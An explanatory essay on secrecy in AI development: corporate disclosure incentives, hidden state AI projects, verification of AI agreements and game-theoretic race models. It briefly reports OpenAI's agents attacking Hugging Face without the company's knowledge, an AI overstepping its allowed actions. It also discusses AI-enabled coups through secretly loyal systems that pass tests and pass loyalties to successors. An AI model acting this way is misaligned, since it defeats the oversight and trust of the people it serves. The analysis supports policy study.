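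ITdaily reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News mentions that those systems included OpenAI's models. Publishing such a paper would have embarrassed OpenAI, but it might also have helped the company by showing it what to fix. These accounts rest on what staff told one newspaper, so they don't show how often DeepMind did this.

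Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure would reduce the present value of the company's future cash flows, whoever causes the loss. A failed safety test can therefore be proprietary if publishing it would lead to a lawsuit, a new regulation or a cancelled contract. The arithmetic in the table works the same way for these costs, since it makes no difference to the company whether it loses money to a rival or to a court.

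Lawsuits give companies a reason to be vague about training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A detailed list of training data would help copyright holders find out whether a company had used their work. It would also help rivals, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is more worried about lawsuits or competition. The company's own explanation may not settle this, because few companies would publicly say they were withholding the list to avoid being sued.

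Governments can also act quickly on news of a flaw. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic turned them off for everyone in response. The company said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible way around Fable 5's restrictions, and that the same technique could affect other companies' models. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Sherwood News, the order followed talks between officials and the head of Amazon, whose researchers had got past some of the restrictions. Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic had hidden the flaw, but the episode gives other companies a reason to keep similar flaws quiet, at least until they have fixed them.

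Fear of how outsiders will react can lead a company to hide its best results as well as its worst. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes an outsider more likely to do something that harms the company. In some versions, the company discloses only middling results. An AI company with an alarmingly capable system might hide its results for the same reason if it expected regulators to step in.

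A company can also hide a bad result even when publishing it would cost nothing, if outsiders don't know whether it has a result. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985. Suppose half of all companies have never run a certain safety test, the other half have results spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a company without a result can't prove that it has none. Companies that scored below about 4.1 will keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell them apart from the untested companies, whose expected score is 5, so they expect a score of about 4.1 from every silent company. If only one company in ten were untested, the cut-off would fall to 2.4. A failure is therefore easiest to hide on a test that many companies might plausibly have skipped.

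A model can score well on a test because the questions, or something close to them, were in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. A rough figure for the overlap would be of little use to a rival, so companies may be withholding it because it could make an impressive score look much less impressive. Some companies may not have measured the overlap properly, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

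*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Many safety findings are imprecise. For example, a researcher may have seen a model behave strangely a few times without knowing why. A company can find plausible reasons, some of them honest, not to publish such a finding.

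### Why companies announce anything

Companies also have strong reasons to publicize their work. A public announcement can attract investors the company does not know, and it often attracts customers and job applicants too. Investors also want evidence that their money is producing something, although a company can show it to them privately. Fundraising does not always require publicity either, since Recursive Superintelligence raised money while it was still a stealth company.

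Researchers press companies to let them publish because their careers depend on it. One told the Financial Times, as relayed by ITdaily, that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer for a researcher". Some left DeepMind directly because of the publishing restrictions. Fortune found that the laboratory's turn towards improving and selling Gemini had made it less attractive to academics, who had come for open-ended science. A company that keeps its methods secret to protect its lead may therefore lose the researchers who could extend that lead.

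Business customers seem to push for openness too. Wan and colleagues found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points. A bank that puts a model into its own products may ask where the training data came from before signing a contract, whereas most people who use a chatbot never ask. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

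An achievement is enough to satisfy most of these audiences. Investors and customers mainly want to know what a model can do. Researchers would also like to publish the method, but a striking result still brings them some credit. When OpenAI published its mathematical results in October 2026, people could admire and check the proofs while the model that produced them stayed private. Publishing the method would have pleased other scientists, but it would also have helped competitors. People who worry about safety would have been interested in a report of a failure, but it would have given most customers a reason to look elsewhere.

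Companies can also claim more than the evidence supports. OpenAI launched Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Disclosure theory assumes that a company can prove what it discloses, but people disagree about what would prove that a model is AGI. A company with a weaker model could easily publish the same slogan.

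Companies sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored below the 5th percentile in Codeforces, a programming competition. Customers would soon have found this out themselves, and publishing some poor scores makes the good ones easier to believe. Smith notes that companies in general disclose more bad news than the standard models can explain. He suggests that some want a reputation for openness and others fear being sued for staying silent. Publicly traded companies also have legal duties to inform investors.

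Some disclosures serve as both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems. Governments needed to know this, but the announcement was also an effective way to show customers how powerful the model was. A weakness in the safeguards on those abilities would have been just as important to governments, but disclosing it would have been much less useful for selling the model.

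## Why would a government or a group seeking power hide a project, and could it stay hidden?

Companies usually want people to know what their AI can do. A government or a group seeking power may want to hide even that, because it plans to seize power before others can react, is breaking an agreement, or fears sabotage. Its ability to keep the secret depends largely on how much new hardware it needs. A state looking for a very large new data centre would probably find it. Finding a forbidden model inside a known data centre would be much harder, and might require an insider to reveal it.

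### Seizing power before others can react

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do enough of this work for a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

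One danger is that a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Suppose a company's AI starts doing most of its research and the company gets a year ahead of everyone else. Whoever controls the newest model could set thousands of copies to work on a takeover, while the police, the courts and rival companies would have only year-old systems to defend themselves with. The same thing could happen within the company if a few executives kept the best system from their colleagues. In both cases, secrecy helps the people attempting the takeover, because outsiders who knew about the system could demand access to it or prepare for what it might do.

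Another danger is a secret loyalty, where a system serves one person while appearing to serve its users or obey the law. Someone with control over training could build this in, and the system might pass every test until that person needed it. An army could then adopt the system without knowing about the loyalty. If the system also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and colleagues also worry about systems that are openly loyal to one person. A head of government who replaced officials with AI that obeyed only him would not need to hide it, and fewer people would be left to refuse an illegal order.

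There is no known case of a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on plotters being able to rely on their AI. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that they could, since OpenAI's agents carried it out without the company's knowledge. But exclusive access is easy to imagine, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already keeping their best models in house in 2026.

### Breaking an agreement

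A state gains most from breaking an arms agreement when its rivals keep to it, so it has to hide the violation or they will start building again.

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Before the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Some of that work was real, but the main purpose was to develop weapons that spread diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat grew to an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 employees and was one part of the programme, which also included military laboratories.

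The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. Satellites could photograph the buildings of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, but not what people were growing inside them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible.

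The West learned the programme's size from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to Paris. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied having a weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Biopreparat had kept its purpose hidden for about 15 years, although many of its employees probably knew only their own part of the work.

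A secret AI project would in some ways be easier to expose than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat could grow germs in the same kind of tanks as a vaccine factory, whereas frontier AI needs specialised chips that very few companies can make. AI researchers also often change employers and talk to friends at other laboratories, while Soviet scientists could rarely go abroad.

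In other ways AI is harder to police. A developer can switch a data centre from permitted to forbidden work without altering the building. If AI does most of the research, the project needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could defect. An AI project might also succeed within a year or two, before anyone as senior as Pasechnik decided to leave.

### Avoiding sabotage

A state with no plan to attack anyone might still hide its project because it expects others to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on the rival project, and could then disrupt training with cyberattacks or, as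 a last resort, bomb the data centre.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The researchers interviewed more than 100 specialists, but the public version of their report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check this claim.

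Deterrence requires states to see each other's projects, but a visible project is also easier to attack. Suppose a state finds every open project and 60% of hidden ones, and sabotages everything it finds. A hidden project then has a 40% chance of escaping attack, while an open one has no chance, so hiding is the better choice unless it has serious drawbacks. If the state leaves open projects alone as long as they stay within agreed limits, openness becomes safer. The threat of sabotage therefore works best with a believable promise not to attack projects that comply.

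Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on espionage to detect hidden projects, since they think AI projects are relatively easy to spy on. They also want states to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, an article whose central idea came from Hendrycks, builds on this approach. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories, where they could walk around the buildings and read messages, code and records of computer use. It argues that a state would gain little by refusing, because spies could still bribe employees or hack the laboratory, and chip production is too concentrated for anyone to hide a large project.

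A commenter on the article objected that inspectors would never see a classified site. A defender of the plan replied that a rival would not need to know what was there, since a state's refusal to reveal it would justify sabotage. That threat would discourage refusal, but states have many ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites, and treating every refusal as proof of guilt could start a war over an innocent project.

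### Why declared goals prove little

A hostile project has an incentive to claim good intentions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention shortly before breaking it, and Biopreparat officially worked to protect people from disease. Many of the AGI projects in the 2020 survey said they wanted to benefit humanity, but a project with other aims could easily have said the same.

An example with invented numbers shows why an inspection can be more informative than a project's stated aims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI projects are hostile, but all 1,000 claim to have good aims. An inspector offers to visit each one, and 80% of the benign projects accept but only 10% of the hostile ones do.

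| What a project does | Benign projects | Hostile projects | Chance that such a project is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professes good aims | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Accepts inspection | 760 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Refuses inspection | 190 | 45 | 19% |

Every developer claims good aims, so the claim leaves the chance that a project is malign at 5%. Refusing inspection raises that chance to about 19%, and accepting lowers it to about 0.7%, before the inspector has looked at anything. But 190 of the 235 projects that refuse are benign, so refusal is a good reason to investigate a project but not to bomb it.

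These results depend on inspections being a small burden for honest projects and a risk for dishonest ones. If only 30% of benign projects accepted inspections, perhaps because they feared for their trade secrets, refusal would raise the chance of a hostile project to just 6%. If inspections were so superficial that 70% of hostile projects accepted them, acceptance would lower the chance to only 4.4%.

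### Finding a hidden data centre

Most plans for catching secret AI projects focus on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but frontier AI also needs large amounts of computing equipment, which is easier to monitor and restrict because it is physical.

Chip sales records are a good place to start looking for a hidden project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory used with them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

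Buyers do get around American export controls, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Ordinary companies may be using the chips for ordinary business, so the estimate does not show that China has a secret AI project of that size. But an inspector who relied on official sales records would have missed the smuggled chips.

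Electricity use is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. A site with several hundred thousand chips uses about as much power as a small city (Scher et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is visible in satellite images.

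Researchers outside government already use these clues. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines satellite images with land records and permits for gas turbines. Epoch AI can do this in the United States partly because such documents are public. In a country that kept them secret, researchers would have to rely more on satellite images.

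Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his test, it found every one above 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four of the smaller ones. No one was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that made a serious effort could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

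Whether a site of that size matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten collect four proposals to ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

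| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |

Satellites are therefore much better for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ calculations than one of 10²⁴, because a site near the edge of detection could pass the lower limit in a few days. But a high limit will not stay useful if better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous systems with fewer calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as algorithms improve.

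In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (an 80% interval, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*). The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is a small share only because the scenario assumes that the world will have far more chips by then. The estimate does not include the chance that someone finds the hidden project later. The team had differing intuitions and describes its uncertainty as substantial.

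Nuclear inspections offer a benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) interprets International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines as aiming for a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The paper estimates risk by multiplying the rate of secret attempts by the chance of missing each one, and adding this up over time. If states made one attempt every five years, inspectors with a 90% detection rate would miss an average of 0.2 attempts in a decade, while those with a 50% rate would miss an average of one. The 90% is a target, however, so it does not show how often inspectors succeed.

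Of the ten states that most experts believe have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). That is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that the public would not know about a programme that had stayed secret. Secrecy may be more common with AI, because a nuclear weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, whereas a powerful model can plan strategy or break into computers while its owner keeps it secret.

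A project's speed matters as much as its overall chance of being detected. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden project. A project that needs ten years has about a 3% chance of finishing before they find it, while one that needs a year has a 70% chance. A search that would be adequate against a weapons programme like Biopreparat could easily fail against a fast AI project.

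### A hidden model inside a known data centre

A government or company can run a secret project in a data centre that everyone knows about, instead of building a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) treats this as a separate problem, because satellites are of little help when the data centre is already known. A data centre may look the same from above and draw much the same power whether it is running a customer service chatbot or training a forbidden model.

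| Evidence | Hidden data centre | Hidden model in a known data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Useful, if records are complete | Little use, since the owner has declared the chips |
| Electricity use | Useful for large sites | Little use on its own |
| Satellite images | Useful for large sites | Almost none |
| Staff movements | May point to the site | May suggest a new project, but not its purpose |
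| Defectors and whistleblowers | Can reveal the site | Can reveal the model and its purpose |
| Inspection | Only after someone finds the site | Useful, if inspectors can see what the chips are doing |

Anyone looking for a hidden model will probably need help from people who work on it. If several well-known researchers stop publishing and move to the same town, a rival may guess that they have started something, and a defector can explain what it is. Scher and Thiergart would use spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews, and think this is feasible within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human spies more important, partly because it will flood other sources with disinformation. But some people never talk, and others exaggerate or lie. Laws that protect whistleblowers may help, but probably much less in a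 state that imprisons people for speaking to foreigners.

Inspectors could also check the chips themselves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that states can't reliably tell from outside what another state is computing. They judge that agreements on what data centres may compute can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a shared data centre that both sides have checked and trust to analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

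*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* is more optimistic about what states can do now. It argues that human inspectors could spot a forbidden training run because AI companies already record their experiments, their chip use and often their employees' screens. That may well be true of a company that keeps honest records and shows them all to inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume a harder case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and will not let foreign inspectors watch.

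### What an inspection can expose

States often refuse inspections even when they want the agreement the inspections would protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that an inspection has to reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but the same information may help an enemy attack that state. If inspectors need to see more than the state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off without the arms race.

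One example Coe and Vaynman give is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors searching for banned weapons could also learn where Iraq's leaders and defences were, which would help the United States if it decided to attack. An Iraqi official could therefore have wanted to limit inspections even if Iraq had no banned weapons left. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races before the Second World War and during the Cold War. The cases they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

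The problem could be worse for AI. A data centre might train a language model in the morning and help an intelligence agency break codes in the afternoon. If an inspector sees only the morning's work, the state can carry out a forbidden training run in the afternoon. But a complete record of what the chips did might reveal whose codes the agency was reading. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

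Keeping military work and large-scale AI training in separate buildings helps because inspectors can enter one without seeing the other. A device may also help if it can confirm that a data centre has followed the rules without revealing anything else, but both sides would still have to trust it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that states would also have to trust the inspectors, believe the original declarations of how many chips exist, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

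Defenders of human inspectors reply that AI companies are already so easy to spy on that inspections would expose little more. This argument is reasonable for commercial secrets, though it will apply less as companies improve their security. It is much weaker for military secrets.

States have sometimes reached a deal by leaving out whatever was hardest to inspect. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. An AI agreement could similarly cover large data centres and leave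 out small or military ones. That would be easier to check, but a government that wanted to hide a project would know to put it in one of the exempt centres.

### One national project or several

Some people want the United States to combine its frontier AI work in a single national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The original Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public and most of its own workers, but Soviet spies infiltrated it and passed on the design.

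Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments for and against a single project. Such a project would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise lead them to neglect safety. But the benefit could be small, because governments can also slow a race through regulation, and because competition sometimes improves safety. Competing companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible, and a monopoly would have less reason to do either.

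The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, which would give it time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by centralising its own development, or by trying harder to steal or sabotage the American project. A single project would probably have better security than several companies because it could draw on government experts, but it would also be a more tempting target.

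A single project would make the most dangerous secrets easier to keep. Companies that compete for customers face pressure to sell their best systems, or something close to them. A project with no Western competitors could reserve its best system for a few officials indefinitely. Secret loyalties in its AI systems would also be harder to expose, because fewer people outside the project would have the skill to look for them. Since the project would work closely with the government, the officials responsible for supervising it might themselves benefit from exclusive access.

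Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that this conclusion could easily be wrong. It is based partly on Forethought's estimate that the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, perhaps because of the incidents in 2026, might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance of slowing down.

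Much also depends on how a government designs the project. It could limit the project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and require it to share nearly up-to-date versions with several private companies. Those companies could adapt and sell the models, so the AI available to the rest of the country would never be far behind what the officials in charge had. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these rules, and Forethought had seen no plan that came close to preventing this.

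## Does a race get safer or more dangerous when rivals can see each other?

Seeing a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. A developer that finds a competitor close behind has a reason to cut safety work, while one that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Rivals that can see each other can also make a deal and notice if someone breaks it. The best-known model of an AI race leaves out deals, and in it, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In newer models, developers respond to one another over time, and in most of these secrecy does more harm than openness.

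### A race without agreements

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

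A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases, which differ in what the teams know. In each case, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The examples below use two teams and µ = 1.

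Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s* × *e*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and now its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The two effects balance when *s* = 1/(2*e*), or when *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 50% at *e* = 1 and zero at *e* = 0.5.

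If everyone knows every capability, the stronger team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = lead/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, at *e* = 0.5 a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses *s* = 0.4. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so a win would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds 40% of the time and the weaker team values that success half as much as its own. The weaker team therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader chose a higher *s*. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 67% at *e* = 1 and 42% at *e* = 0.5.

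In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). Stronger teams take more care because they expect to win anyway, but at *e* = 1 even the strongest possible team chooses only *s* = 0.5. The average risk is 67% at *e* = 1 and 56% at *e* = 0.5.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

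| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The table supports this conclusion if the alternative is that nobody knows anything. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

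Today's frontier developers can test their own models, so secrecy can't return them to that state of ignorance. Hiding progress moves the race from the last column of the table towards the one before it. At µ = 1, this shift makes no difference when enmity is total and makes the race more dangerous when enmity is 0.5. Secrecy reduces the risk only in the lower four rows, where capability matters more.

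When teams can't see each other, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. That becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When teams can see each other, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, and the chance of a close race falls much more slowly as µ grows. At *e* = 1, doubling µ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk to a quarter of its earlier level in a hidden race, but only to about half in a visible one.

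Adding teams usually raises the risk. At µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five increases it from 42% to 67% in a visible race and from 56% to 72% in a hidden one. Extra teams can lower the risk in a hidden race where capability matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% to about 1%.

### When luck affects who wins

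In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but gives the state with the lower score some chance of winning.

The role of luck in the race depends on a parameter called decisiveness, or *m*. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is ahead by 0.2 wins 73% of the time at *m* = 5 and 98% of the time at *m* = 20. Less decisive races are usually safer because a state gains less from cutting corners when luck matters more.

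Luck also affects whether secrecy helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44. At those values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of just under 50% whether or not the teams can see each other. When luck is added, the hidden race is more dangerous if *m* is below about 6, and the visible race is more dangerous at higher values on the graph. At *m* = 6, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

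When two evenly matched states know they are close, a small change in safety has the greatest effect on who wins. They therefore cut corners heavily when the race is decisive, but quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter more. A weak state that can't see its rival responds more slowly because it already expects to be behind, so it keeps taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed. Secrecy may be safer near the end of the race or in a well-understood field. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work,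 and the race became secret and expensive.

It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. OpenAI accurately predicted part of GPT-4's performance, which suggests that extra computing power brings fairly predictable gains and that *m* is high. But a company can lose its lead if a rival has an unexpected idea, and AI has no agreed finish line. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous if developers believe it.

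They also consider what happens if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This is more realistic for AI, because a company can lose control of a system without being ahead. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, µ and *e* are both 1, and the higher score always wins. If only the winner's precautions matter, each team chooses *s* = 0.5. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team takes fewer precautions because they now do only half as much to protect its prize, while going faster helps it as much as before.

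In the models, the trailing side's attitude also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that trailing is dangerous in itself. Telling a developer that it is behind may therefore be harmful if it still thinks it can win, but harmless if it has given up.

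### Disclosing only if the other side does

A developer may be willing to reveal its capabilities only if its rival does the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both sides would want such a deal at µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, because every team, whatever its capability, expects to do better in a visible race than in a hidden one. The strongest possible team's expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.75, and the weakest team's from 0.17 to 0.38. They gain because the winner is more careful on average, and even the loser puts some value on a safe outcome.

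At µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the deal fails because the strongest team would refuse it. That team's expected payoff would drop from 1 to 0.75. In a hidden race it can be completely safe because it knows it will almost certainly win, but in a visible race it might find it has a close rival and have to reduce safety. Refusing would still partly reveal its strength, since the rival could guess that only a strong team would refuse.

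Even when both sides want to disclose, neither may want to go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied a way around this, in which agents commit to revealing private information only if the others have made a matching commitment. The condition is essential in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A rival can take advantage of a company that promises to be careful no matter what, but it has a reason to make the same promise if the company's promise depends on it.

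Proving that the promise is real is difficult. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires agents to reveal the source code of their models, which may be impractical. Two computer programs could in principle read each other's code and check what the other will do. But a company's board has no source code for a rival to read, and showing a rival the code of its best AI system would give away what the company most wanted to protect. A trusted intermediary could instead collect both disclosures and release them at the same time, but someone would still have to check that they were true.

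### When developers can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, but real developers make new choices every few months. A company that sees its rival speed up can therefore speed up too, and the threat of this response can keep both careful.

Suppose two companies each earn 3 a quarter as long as both keep to a safe pace. A company that secretly speeds up earns 5 a quarter until its rival notices, and after that they race and earn 1 each. If a company values next quarter's earnings at 90% of this quarter's, cheating pays only if it can stay hidden for at least seven quarters. For a more impatient company, which values them at 70%, two quarters are enough. The faster rivals can detect cheating, the more impatient they can be and still keep to the safe pace.

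A rival's threat to race in the second year deters cheating only if the cheater can't win permanently before then. The belief that AI offers a decisive prize therefore weakens cooperation, as well as increasing the temptation to cut corners.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a more realistic version of the race. Two companies can change their speed at any time, and each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

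The companies' behaviour depends on the size of the risk. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they advanced only as fast as safety research, and that racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster. In this model, both companies would prefer to race together as long as that risk was below about 10%. At somewhat higher risk, racing and restraint can each be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. At still higher risk, racing is no longer stable. The companies count only their own lost profits, so they accept far more danger than the public would. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to society.

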